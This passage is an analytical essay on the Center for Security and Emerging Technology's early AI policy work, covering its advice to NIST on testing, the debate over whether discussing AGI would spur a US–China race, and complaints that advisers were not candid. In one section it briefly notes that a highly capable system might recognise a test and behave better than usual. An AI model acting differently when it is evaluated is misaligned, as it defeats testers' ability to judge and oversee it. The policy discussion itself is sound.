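CSET's advice to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a good test of this argument because it was specific and arrived while the agency was still deciding what to do. In February 2019 an executive order told NIST to plan the federal government's part in setting standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. On 31 May CSET (2019) sent the agency a letter that defined a trustworthy system as one that consistently works as intended across its prescribed domain of use. A system might fail because someone attacked it, because its designers had specified the wrong goal, or because real conditions differed from its training data. Without common measures of trustworthiness, developers were likely to be either too careful or not careful enough.

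CSET thought more research was needed before NIST could write the missing standards. It proposed that researchers first classify the uses of AI, then work out how a system might fail in each use and how much harm would follow, and only then develop measures and benchmarks. For this work it wanted a National AI Testbed, a digital platform with public and restricted data, code and testing environments, where researchers could try out academic, commercial and government models.

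The benefits are easy to see for an ordinary system, such as software an army might buy to identify vehicles in drone footage. Testers could run the software on footage from places and weather absent from its training data, add images designed to fool it, and count the errors. The army could then compare products and write a maximum error rate into the contract.

The same facility would be useful for much more capable systems. CSET pointed out that it could give researchers secure access to models too risky to publish, such as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had declined to release in full that year because it feared misuse. The testbed could admit only vetted researchers or restrict what they could do with the model. A government that had run such a facility for years would have experienced testers and a secure place for them to work when a dangerous model appeared. In the letter, CSET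 also listed misspecified goals among the causes of failure, which is close to the central worry about AGI. It described standards as a prerequisite for treaties on the economic and military use of AI.

CSET's definition of trustworthiness fits AGI less well. A system that can attempt almost any task has no narrow domain of use, so tests based on known uses would miss much of what it might do. It might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. The letter did not address either problem, and a testbed designed only for vehicle recognition would not have solved them.

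In July CSET (2019) wrote again to comment on NIST's draft plan. It warned that pressure to get products to market might lead companies to neglect safety standards, and noted that early industry efforts had concentrated on matters such as training performance. It also recommended performance-based standards, which set a required result and leave the method to the developer, because they keep working as the technology changes and are less likely to stifle innovation. Being able to adapt to new technology would matter even more for AGI standards, since nobody in 2019 knew how developers might build AGI.

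NIST took up the general idea but not the central proposal. The executive summary of its final plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), lists testbeds among the useful tools and calls for research on trustworthiness, but does not propose a national testbed. The plan's discussion of timing recommends regular review of standards but does not mention performance-based ones. The draft had already discussed testbeds before CSET's second letter, so their appearance in the final version is little evidence of that letter's influence.

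NIST later took on much of the work that CSET had described. According to NIST's request for public comment, an executive order of October 2023 directed it to start evaluating AI capabilities and to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test frontier models before their release. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CSET seems to have been right that the government would need to be able to test AI systems. It is much less clear whether its letters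 helped to bring this about, because the executive order came four years after them, when AI was far more capable.

### Research led by its customers

Critics can object that a think tank which judges itself by its usefulness to officials will drift towards whatever officials already ask about. Officials read and praise the reports that answer their questions, and those reports help the think tank get its next meeting. A report on something officials have never thought about brings neither praise nor meetings, so a subject can disappear from the think tank's work without anyone forbidding it.

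In 2019 officials were asking about China, and the interview contains some evidence that CSET's work drifted toward their questions. Toner said CSET had not yet begun to study how AI might change security beyond autonomous weapons, though she was keen to do this later. She also wanted Washington to think harder about how to live with a richer and more powerful China, a discussion she described as still "a little bit heretical".

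Toner's later remarks show why this focus might matter. In the 80,000 Hours transcript of her 2025 interview, she said that "China bad" had been one of the few things people in US policy agreed on, so a measure that hurt China could win support without a clear goal. She said the official reasons for restricting chip sales shifted from China's military and human rights abuses to its ability to build very advanced AI, and then to American market share. An analyst who offers officials a tool for one purpose cannot stop them from using it for another. This should trouble anyone who shares Danzig's fear that a single-minded pursuit of superiority makes the worst risks from AI more likely.

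CSET's defenders can reply that, although officials chose many of the questions, CSET reached its own answers and was willing to challenge its readers' views. In 2025 Toner told Wiblin that, when CSET began, the common view was that skilled immigration helped the economy but only harmed national security, because foreigners might steal secrets or take their training home. CSET's early work argued that immigration also made the country more secure, since so much of the American technology industry depended on it.

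They can also point to CSET's commitment to using data. Toner told ChinaTalk that there had been a giant gulf between the systems people could test and hypothetical worries about future ones. She said the gulf had narrowed over the previous two years, so that researchers could study current systems and extrapolate, and that CSET was hiring someone to work on frontier AI. On this account, CSET's early work left out AGI partly because the centre had no data on it.

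These replies answer only part of the objection. The immigration work shows that CSET reached its conclusions independently, but the critics object to the questions it studied. An official who asked about Chinese talent might get a surprising answer and still never hear that a very capable system could be difficult to control. One of Toner's own examples from 2019 supports the critics, because leaders are unlikely to commission a study of a problem they don't foresee. She suggested that much of the suffering in the trenches of the First World War might have been avoidable if military leaders had understood in advance what machine guns would do.

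### Policies that depend on expecting very capable AI

The argument that the same measures help in both cases also has limits, because some policies make little sense unless one expects very capable AI. One example is a rule requiring developers to report large training runs. Training a model harms nobody directly, and a regulator concerned with biased lending software or unsafe cars would look at how companies use a system, whatever its size. The rule makes sense if one expects more computing power to produce more capable models, and thinks some of these could be dangerous before they reach the market.

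The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a system in which the US government would track and license the hardware for frontier AI, as well as the creation and release of frontier systems. This would probably require substantial new legislation, which Congress would be very unlikely to pass just to prevent failures of ordinary software. International limits on development would be even harder to achieve. Toner told Wiblin in 2025 that governments agreed very little on what AGI was, whether anyone could build it soon or whether that would be good, so the groundwork for talks was missing. More discussion of AGI would not have been enough to lay that groundwork, since by her account the American and Chinese governments were barely talking about anything.

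Other policies look good for ordinary reasons but doubtful to someone worried about AGI. Admitting more AI researchers, one of CSET's main early recommendations, strengthens the American industry and may also speed up AI. Muehlhauser asked in 2020 whether faster progress would improve the outcome, perhaps because economic growth makes politics more cooperative, or worsen it by leaving less time to prepare. He did not have an answer. The main proposals divide roughly as follows:

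| Policy | Case based on existing systems | Case if very capable AI is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for safety and reliability | Strong | Strong, though tests of narrow uses would miss a good deal |
| Government testing of models | Strong | Strong |
| More officials who understand AI | Strong | Strong |
| Limits on automating nuclear command | Strong | Strong |
| Export controls on chipmaking machines | Strong for those who want to slow China's chip industry | Mixed: they influence who can build advanced AI but may sharpen rivalry |
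| Easier immigration for AI researchers | Strong | Uncertain, because it may speed up AI |
| Reporting of large training runs | Weak | Strong |
| Licences to build or release frontier models | Weak | Strong if regulators can identify dangerous models |
| International limits on AI development | Very weak | Strong if countries can verify them |

The near-term programs were therefore well suited to the first four policies and had little reason to work on the last three. Their defenders can argue that in 2019 it was too early to recommend the last three. Open Philanthropy itself had no concrete list of intermediate goals that it thought would improve the outcome of transformative AI, because its expectations were still changing too much. NIST warned in its plan that standards written too early may not fit the technology and can impede innovation.

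Some of the near-term work would also make the later policies easier to carry out. A licensing agency would need to test models, and a reporting rule would need officials who could understand the reports. But somebody would still have to decide how large a training run must be before a company reports it, which agency should receive the report, and what law allows the government to demand it. Analysts who worked only on existing systems had no particular reason to study these questions.

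## The case that talking about AGI would have done harm

A think tank could have done this near-term work and still mentioned AGI now and then, in a final chapter or a private briefing. Some people who took AGI seriously thought even this might be a mistake. They feared that officials who came to believe in AGI would try to build it before anyone else, pass bad laws about it, or turn it into a political fight. If they were right, think tanks were wiser to keep quiet about AGI even with officials who were eager to listen.

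This argument rests on an attention hazard, the danger that pointing out a technology's strategic importance leads others to pursue it harder. People who believed in the hazard had a reason to follow a discretion norm, an informal understanding that they should not push officials or the public to consider AGI or extinction risk. Whether the hazard was real is a separate question from whether people followed the norm.

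### How talk of AGI might start a race

Anyone who warns about AGI has to explain that it would be enormously powerful and that the people who built it might be unable to control it. The first point is much easier to grasp. An official who remembers only that point may decide that their own country has to build it first, in which case the warning has helped to start a race. National security officials seem especially likely to react this way, because much of their job is to keep the country ahead of its rivals. The overworked staff whom Toner described in 2019 might also have had time to take in only the first point.

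Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, described both reactions to AI that could automate scientific and technological progress in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. In his "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from developing such AI too hastily or recklessly, and countries may have to coordinate to relieve the pressure to race. In his "competition" frame, what matters is which governments and companies develop it. One person can hold both concerns, but they often lead to opposite policies. Someone worried about haste might want governments to spend less on AI and talk more to China, while someone worried about who wins might want the reverse.

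On this view, a government that half understands AGI could be more dangerous than one that has never heard of it, because it would want the technology without understanding why to fear it. A government that fully understood the danger might hold back or seek an agreement with its rivals, but a think tank that raises the subject cannot be sure its readers will understand the danger that well.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain why AGI might provoke rivals more than ordinary AI does (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first country to build it might gain a decisive advantage. Some analysts worry that this country could find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even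 a superintelligent attacker. But states may act on such fears whether or not they are justified. A state that expects a rival to overtake it might be quick to use its weapons in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each side could badly misjudge the other's strength.

The electricity comparison that Toner preferred in 2019 has none of these implications, since a country that adopts electricity a year late loses only a little growth. If AGI works as Rendall and colleagues fear, a country that develops it a year after a rival might think it has lost for good.

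### Early laws and political damage

Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might draw "premature regulatory attention" to AI, but was reassured because it believed the centre shared its interest in caution and was "well-positioned to communicate carefully". So the foundation had thought about how the centre would speak as well as what it would study. But the passage is about emerging technologies in general and does not mention AGI, and communicating carefully could just mean being accurate.

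Some people who feared a catastrophe from AI also feared regulation. The fullest explanation from the time is *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017), by Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy program at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and from which many people in the field came. He reported a "wide consensus" among them that nobody should yet propose concrete AI policies, apart from a few safe recommendations. They did not know whether they wanted tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning, a national AI laboratory, more government research money, or strict liability for accidents.

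Flynn thought mistakes would be hard to undo. Someone who has just lobbied successfully for a law will struggle to get the opposite law passed, and "it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it". He considered only three recommendations robust: governments should fund safety research, commit themselves to the common good and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, international research projects in fairly neutral countries. Miles Brundage, who commented on a draft, pointed out that a large new project of this kind might leak information and politicise the issue too soon. He suggested that governments could instead subsidise developers who opened themselves to inspection.

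One of Flynn's recommendations partly conflicts with the discretion norm, because it is hard to persuade a government to avoid an arms race in advanced AI without telling it what such a race would be for.

A reader replied under Flynn's post that waiting could do as much harm as a mediocre recommendation. In the meantime, other groups, most of them less concerned about rigour and public welfare, would promote their own policies and gain contacts and a reputation, which would give them more say over later decisions. The Chinese government had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, so the reader had some reason to think that policymakers would not wait for the research to finish. The reader used Flynn's own point, that early steps are hard to reverse, as a reason to speak sooner.

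People also worried about party politics and ridicule. If one American party adopted the fear of AGI as a cause, the other might oppose it for that reason alone, and safety rules could then change with every election. Ridicule could be just as damaging, because officials might start to associate ordinary work on testing and standards with science fiction. The worry about ridicule was realistic in 2016. In her memoir of that year's campaign, Hillary Clinton recalled that visits to Silicon Valley had left her alarmed about AI and that her staff dreaded hearing her talk about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, though she added that maybe she should have.

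### The arithmetic of speaking up

Open Philanthropy's calculations about sign uncertainty also apply to the decision whether to talk about AGI. Suppose that talking has a probability *p* of leading officials to take useful precautions, with a benefit of size *G*, and a probability *q* of setting off a race or some other harm of size *H*. The expected value of talking is *pG* − *qH*. If the benefit and the harm are equally large, talking is worthwhile when it is more likely to help than to hurt. If the harm is twice as large, talking has to be more than twice as likely to help as to hurt.

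A single speaker's effect also depends on what other people would have done. If a company or a rival analyst would have started the same race anyway, the speaker did not cause it. Nor did the speaker cause any benefits that would have come anyway. The first two rows of the table below are the foundation's figures, and the others are variations on them.

| Case | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Value of speaking |
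|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of harm | 40% × 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Some chance of equal harm | 40% × 100 | 20% × 100 | 20 |
| Harm twice as large | 40% × 100 | 20% × 200 | 0 |
| Others would have caused three-quarters of the harm anyway | 40% × 100 | 5% × 100 | 35 |
| Others would have caused three-quarters of both | 10% × 100 | 5% × 100 | 5 |

The case for silence therefore depends heavily on how often officials who hear about AGI also take in the problem of controlling it, and on who else would raise the subject and how. Nobody knew either of these in 2019. If the others were mostly people with something to sell, they would probably spread the excitement about AGI without the problem of control. A careful analyst would then add little to the danger of a race, and might be the only person to explain why a race was dangerous. But if officials would otherwise have heard nothing for years, silence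 could provide a good deal of extra time, which would be valuable only if somebody used it to prepare.

Waiting also lets a think tank change its mind later, an advantage that these sums leave out. Once it has persuaded a government that AGI would decide the balance of power, it cannot take the idea back. This favours silence early on, when little is known, but the advantage shrinks as other people start talking.

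In Open Philanthropy's account, Muehlhauser also explained that a grant's expected benefit per dollar had to exceed the foundation's threshold, not just be positive. Uncertainty about whether a promising idea would do good or harm could push it below that threshold. He had met this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other areas, such as technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A research director could reason the same way. If a report on visas is worth 30 units and a report on AGI is worth 20, the director could reasonably publish the one on visas without concluding that discussing AGI would do more harm than good.

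Muehlhauser offered his figures only as an illustration and did not apply them to talk of AGI. They clarify the disagreement but do not show that silence was right. Someone who already believes that officials will race can choose a value of *q* that justifies saying nothing, and someone who trusts officials can choose one that justifies speaking.

### Signs that people held back on purpose

Flynn's post is the best evidence from the time that people in this field took attention hazards seriously. He listed information, attention and reputation hazards among the subjects needing research. In an endnote, he wrote that he had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad. They had offered these arguments tentatively, alongside equally counter-intuitive ones for invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity.

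Dafoe, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser were among those who read drafts of the post, although Flynn warned readers not to treat them as endorsing it. Flynn later joined CSET as a research fellow, and Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* also lists him as the founding assistant director of the Oxford governance centre. Some of the people who funded and staffed the early programs were therefore almost certainly familiar with these ideas.

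The post reports a consensus against proposing policies too early, but it does not show that there was an agreement to avoid the term AGI. Flynn also wrote openly about transformative AI on a public website, which suggests he was not trying to keep the subject secret. He advised readers to seek positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act quickly once researchers had worked out what to recommend. This suggests a plan to prepare first and press for policies later. The post now carries a notice that it is no longer endorsed.

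In a 2023 online discussion, one participant recalled a "conscious effort" over many years to keep AI risks from becoming a leading political issue. The participant attributed it to many effective altruists and members of the overlapping rationalist community, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The participant thought the Future of Humanity Institute might have had other motives, such as not alienating machine learning researchers.

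This is direct testimony that a norm of discretion existed, but the participant was describing a loose community and did not mention any instructions to CSET, CNAS or the Wilson Center. The norm described was to keep the subject from becoming politically prominent, which is different from hiding it. The participant was arguing that politicians had heard about the risk many times, and listed examples.

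Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, recalled something similar when he interviewed Toner in 2025. He said people had asked him whether talking about competition with China would speed up the race, a question he clearly found silly. He did not say who they were, and they were worried about discussing China, not AGI. But his story shows that some people applied the idea of an attention hazard quite broadly. Schneider also said he had spent years trying to convince people that competition with China mattered, but they found the idea "too spicy". He credited Matheny with persuading funders to take the subject seriously.

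### What happened when others named AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, to which Toner had testified in 2019, recommended that the government create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues treat this as a sign that a story about an AI race had taken hold in the United States. They also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

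By January 2025, the heads of AI companies were raising AGI directly with US leaders. Days before Trump's inauguration that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him by phone that the industry would achieve AGI during his administration, according to three people familiar with the call (Japan Times, 2025). Altman was preparing an announcement that would make OpenAI central to the new administration's AI plans, and the newspaper describes him as appealing to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal.

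The think tanks' restraint did not prevent politicians from hearing about AGI, which weakens the case for silence, and Altman had a commercial interest in making AGI sound near and desirable. But the commission's response supports that case. As the advocates of silence had feared, the commission took AGI seriously and concluded that the United States should hurry. Five months earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in a widely read series of essays that the free world must prevail in the contest for superintelligence. The commission's report does not mention him, and the timing alone is weak evidence that his essays influenced it.

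The hazard seems to have been real, and a few think tanks seem to have been unable to contain it. The chance of harm was high, but a careful analyst who discussed AGI would have been responsible for only a small share of it. Silence could still have delayed the race. If CSET had made AGI a major subject in Washington in 2019, the commission might have called for a crash program then, when safety research was less advanced. Nobody can know whether that would have happened, and calling it likely assumes that officials in 2019 would have believed what they heard about AGI.

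The fear of heavy early regulation has held up less well, at least in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians have cited the race with China to argue against rules. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Trump withdrew his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its safeguards onerous, and asked for a plan to sustain American dominance. People who worried in 2019 that attention would bring too many rules too soon had not foreseen that attention focused on competition would become a reason to have fewer.

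The political damage has also been less permanent than some people feared. Toner told Schneider that the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, had been awful. A year later the state convened an expert panel, adopted its recommendations and passed a less controversial bill. In Washington, she saw bitter disagreement about AI within Trump's own coalition, between technology investors and executives who wanted to push ahead and populists who would rather slow down. A split between the two parties would have made safety a partisan cause, but this was not such a split. California's experience suggests that a subject can recover from a bad first fight, although one state is weak evidence about Congress.

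### Whether talk of competition fed the race

Critics also object that the programs kept quiet about AGI but spoke freely about competition with China, and so encouraged a race anyway. The programs did use such language. An early CSET paper on chips was about maintaining America's "competitive advantage", and CNAS called its main statement on AI *The American AI Century*.

People were warning about this language at the time. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, argued that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Countries that constantly compare themselves with one another come to fear falling behind and to see ethical objections as obstacles. Anyone who avoided talking about AGI for fear of starting a race had the same reason to be careful when talking about China. Open Philanthropy in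 particular should have recognized the point, because it had endorsed Danzig's similar warning in its case for CSET.

According to a more recent critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. The stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to gain investment or looser rules. On this account, the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. If belief in a race can make it real, everyone who repeated the story, including well-meaning think tanks, has some responsibility for the result.

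Some people who shared the funder's concerns have wondered whether its own circle did more than repeat the story. In an online discussion after the commission's recommendation, one participant passed on what they described as rumours that a substantial part of the policy community around Open Philanthropy had been hawkish on China for years, and that several leaders had agreed with Aschenbrenner about China. The participant put the chance that this was true at about 50 percent, told readers to treat it with great caution and invited the people concerned to explain their views.

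Others in the discussion remembered CSET very differently. One recalled that its early research debunked inflated claims about Chinese AI, partly to calm fears that might lead to a race, though this person found its support for export controls harder to classify. The published record fits this account better. Toner told the commission in 2019 that trying to lock AI research inside the United States would fail, and Kania objected to the word "race" altogether. Schneider remembered funders who found competition with China too controversial, which also fits poorly with the idea that they had been hawks all along. But private views may differ from published ones, and the chip work did aim to keep China behind.

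Toner replies that her critics have misjudged how much AI mattered. When she entered the field around 2017, she told ChinaTalk, people in AI would ask why anyone talked about a race with China and then explain why AI was not really a race. She thought they were missing that the US national security establishment was reorganising itself around competition with China in general, and that AI was "only one small manifestation" of it. Officials therefore regarded the AI community's objections as irrelevant. She agreed that the American AI industry now uses the rivalry to justify everything from faster permits for data centres to avoiding regulation.

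Toner has worked at CSET since it began and so has an interest in this answer, but other evidence supports part of it. The 2019 review of ethical guidelines described an AI race as already well established in practice, when CSET had barely started publishing. China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI two years earlier. A new think tank is very unlikely to have created the rivalry.

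Toner's reply is much weaker evidence that the programs had no influence on the form the rivalry took. Two governments can compete over trade, ships or telecommunications without treating AI as the main prize. CSET's work on the chip supply chain gave a general rivalry a specific focus. A reader can accept everything Toner said about 2017 and still think that CSET helped make AI more central to the rivalry.

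Historians could test these accounts against each other. If officials were drafting plans to hold back Chinese AI before 2019, and later versions did not borrow from CSET, that would favour Toner. Evidence that the drafts began to treat AI as decisive only after CSET's briefings, and repeated CSET's reasoning, would favour her critics. A comparison with 5G might help, because Washington came to see it as a contest with China too. If officials used the same language about 5G without a comparable group of safety-motivated analysts advising them, the analysts probably mattered less to AI policy. Chinese records would be even more useful, since they might show whether planners in Beijing were reacting to American talk about AI, to American restrictions on chips, or to neither.

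None of this would show how officials would have responded to a careful warning about AGI. Researchers could study that more directly by giving different briefings to similar groups of congressional staff. One group would read that AGI may be powerful, another would read that it may be powerful and hard to control, and a third would read only about existing systems. If the second group became more cautious, the advocates of silence would have overestimated the danger, but if it became as eager to race as the first, the advocates would have had good reason to worry. However, today's staff have lived with ChatGPT for years, and their predecessors in 2019 might have reacted quite differently.

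## The charge that the programs were not candid

Some critics with opposing aims agree that the programs owed officials an honest account of AGI, whatever the officials then did with it. Those who consider AGI an urgent danger complain that advisers who shared their fear kept it from the government. Others think AGI is speculative and object that its believers paid for a place in Washington and used ordinary policy work to secure it.

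### The complaint from people who fear AGI

*Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, a 2023 essay by Leahy and Gabe, makes the charge most bluntly. Connor Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe is evidently Gabriel Alfour, his colleague there. They had discussed a halt to AGI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and they kept meeting people who thought a halt would be best but could not happen. These people believed this, so they argued for something achievable and kept quiet about what they really wanted, while taking care never to say anything false. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something untrue.

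They also argue that when credible people say nothing, anyone who speaks looks like a crank, which gives the next person more reason to keep quiet. Leahy and Gabe had often heard that they were in the minority, because people close to Open Philanthropy seemed content to let AI companies carry on. Similarly, an official in 2020 who knew that CSET was the best-funded AI think tank in Washington, and found nothing about AGI in its reports on chips and visas, could reasonably have concluded that serious analysts were not worried about it.

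A commenter made a milder accusation in a 2023 online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development. The commenter thought "the world was deceived", though not exactly lied to, because many people and organisations had explicitly decided against public outreach. The participant who recalled a "conscious effort" to keep AI risks from becoming a leading political issue replied that leaders had known more than this implied. Barack Obama, for example, had discussed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a magazine in 2016. This is a good answer to the idea that nobody in power had heard of the debate, but it does not address the point about outreach.

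Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that this kind of caution also fails to achieve its own aims. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really feared. The boldest answer was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

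Soares thinks people notice when a proposal is far too small for the fear behind it. His example is SB 1047, the California bill on large AI models, which by his account more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. If its supporters really expected everyone to die, he writes, asking for annual reports would look "fishy". He quotes Ted Cruz and JD Vance describing AI regulation as a burden on a growing industry, and takes this as evidence that politicians had not understood what the bill was for. A friend who had helped draft the bill thought instead that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode did not settle which of them was right.

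Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, directs the complaint at think tanks. He started a campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI to brief lawmakers on extinction risk. He believes most policymakers had never heard of AGI or the case that it could cause extinction, so the main task was to inform them. He says think tanks instead acted as though officials knew the argument and needed persuading, which made the think tanks anxious to seem respectable. Policy experts warned Alfour that politicians could not hear about such things, and some advised him to focus on "current issues". He says the lawmakers who have since supported his campaign proved them wrong.

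This criticism all dates from 2023 or later, and much of it concerns decisions made after 2020. Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They wanted people to call for an immediate stop, which was hardly under discussion in 2019. Soares acknowledges in a footnote that courage working in 2025 does not show that it would have worked in 2023, and its success in 2025 is even weaker evidence about 2019.

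The complaint can still hold after the change of date if it rests on what an adviser owes a client. If a surveyor hired to inspect a roof comes to believe that the whole house is sliding down a hill, but reports only on the roof, the buyer has every right to be angry, even if the report is accurate. On this view, a CSET analyst who privately thought AGI might end in catastrophe should have told the officials who relied on CSET for advice about AI, even though they had asked only about chips.

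### When silence is dishonest

Readers of Leahy and Gabe's essay objected that it stretched the word "lying". One pointed out that someone who favours a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. By that standard, a researcher who privately thought about AGI while working on visas did nothing wrong.

*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the essay, describes another critic, who appealed to the oath that witnesses take in court. Witnesses promise "the whole truth" as well as the truth, so the critic argued that leaving something out must be different from lying. The follow-up presents this as the worst of the objections. The critic seems right about what the word "lying" means, but the oath also shows that people sometimes demand more than an absence of lies when a decision is important and the listener cannot check. Advice to a government about a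 dangerous technology arguably meets both conditions.

*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), an online debate about the essay between Oliver Habryka and OliviaJ, offers a more useful standard. Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where much of this community argues. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and then moved to Washington, where she became more sympathetic to people working with the government. She usually didn't mind people being very private if they answered direct questions honestly, but she disliked it when they played down their fears, for example by mentioning "some chance of catastrophe" when they thought catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

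Toner's 2019 interview with Wiblin is the nearest thing to a test of CSET by this standard. When he raised general AI, she answered directly about CSET's remit. The exchange gives no evidence of dishonesty, but it reveals very little about her beliefs because he never asked what she expected.

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ raised a further problem, which can arise even when every statement is accurate. She said that policy people often talk about AI's immense potential and immense risks, and say that governments should balance innovation with safety, which is not how someone who thinks we might all die would normally talk. She would not call it lying, but she suspected that officials who heard it would never take the danger seriously enough to do anything drastic. CSET's *AI Accidents* has some of this quality, since it includes a story about a machine pursuing the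 wrong goal, told in the even tone of a paper about industrial safety. That tone was right if Arnold and Toner thought it fairly reflected the danger.

### The complaint from people who doubt AGI

Politico made the best-known case for the opposite complaint in October 2023, when its investigation found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the network was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks and might divert Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner.

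Within days, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) also reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had opened in the capital in recent months, most of them linked to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

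These reports concern later programs, but the method they describe is relevant to CSET. A sceptic can agree that near-term work earns trust for later and treat that as the accusation. On this view, officials thought they were getting advice on visas and chips, while the funder was also building influence for a purpose that most of those officials would have thought outlandish. The document that best supports this argument is the 2017 post in which Flynn, who later joined CSET, advised readers to seek influence first and settle on policies afterwards.

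Sceptics care about motive because officials use it to judge advice. An official who knows that a chip company paid for a report on chip subsidies will read it warily. According to the Washington Examiner, effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to favour export controls. A hawkish official might therefore welcome an analyst's work on chips without realising that the analyst's funder had a different goal.

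Some people inside the field understand why outsiders are suspicious. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Richard Ngo, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as saying that an observer cannot easily tell how far to trust stated motives when they lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking. Another researcher, Daniel Filan, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change. Transformer also quotes a Brookings Institution article which says that talk of AI safety often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms that marginalised people already suffer. If that is right, the money did damage by taking attention from other problems, even if everyone involved was sincere.

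The sceptics' case is weakest where it suggests a commercial plot. Lazzaro compares the fellowships with the nearly $69 million that five large technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022, and urges readers to look for commercial motives. She also explains that a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows. Nothing in Open Philanthropy's grant records suggests that it founded CSET to make money for AI companies, and CSET's work on safety standards would have been an unlikely way to do that. The stronger charge is that one donor with an unusual belief about the future paid for a large share of the advice Washington received on AI, and many of the people who took the advice did not know about the belief.

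### What an official could have found out in 2020

Both complaints conflate different things that a program might hide: who paid for it, why they paid, and what its staff believed. An official who read a CSET report in 2020 and wanted to know more could have learned a good deal about CSET's funding but almost nothing about its staff's beliefs.

| What a program might hide | What was public in 2020 | Where an official could find it |
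|---|---|---|
| Who paid | $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy | The foundation's grant page, online since 2019 |
| Why they paid | Fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe | The foundation's pages on AI risk, from 2016 onwards |
| What staff believed | Very little | A few remarks in interviews, such as Toner's with Wiblin |

CSET's own website also showed a connection to its funder. Toner's staff biography says that she had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI while at Open Philanthropy. Barry Cotter copied the biography into a forum post some time after her 2019 testimony to Congress's China commission. People trying to conceal where the centre came from would hardly have mentioned Open Philanthropy in the biography of its director of strategy, so the charge of concealment fails as far as funding is concerned.

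The motive was also public, but to find it an official had to go from the grant page to the foundation's account of its work on AI risk. Nothing in a report about visas would have prompted anyone to do that.

The fullest explanation came too late for most of that year's readers. Open Philanthropy's general account of its AI governance grants refers to Joe Biden as president-elect, so it was published after the November election. Even there, the most striking passage is in a footnote, where Muehlhauser explains that the foundation's work on AI risk was part of a portfolio inspired by longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the very long-term future. He adds that the foundation was particularly interested in scenarios such as "prepotent AI", meaning AI that would transform the world and that humanity could not stop. He says he mostly wrote about "transformative AI"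 because he hoped readers would find it more concrete than "AI systems of likely longtermist importance".

The foundation that was CSET's main funder published its worry about machines nobody could stop, with references, so the sceptics are wrong if they mean that it kept this motive secret. But they are right that most officials probably did not know about it. An official could have read CSET's work for two years, and found it excellent, without learning of the foundation's worry.

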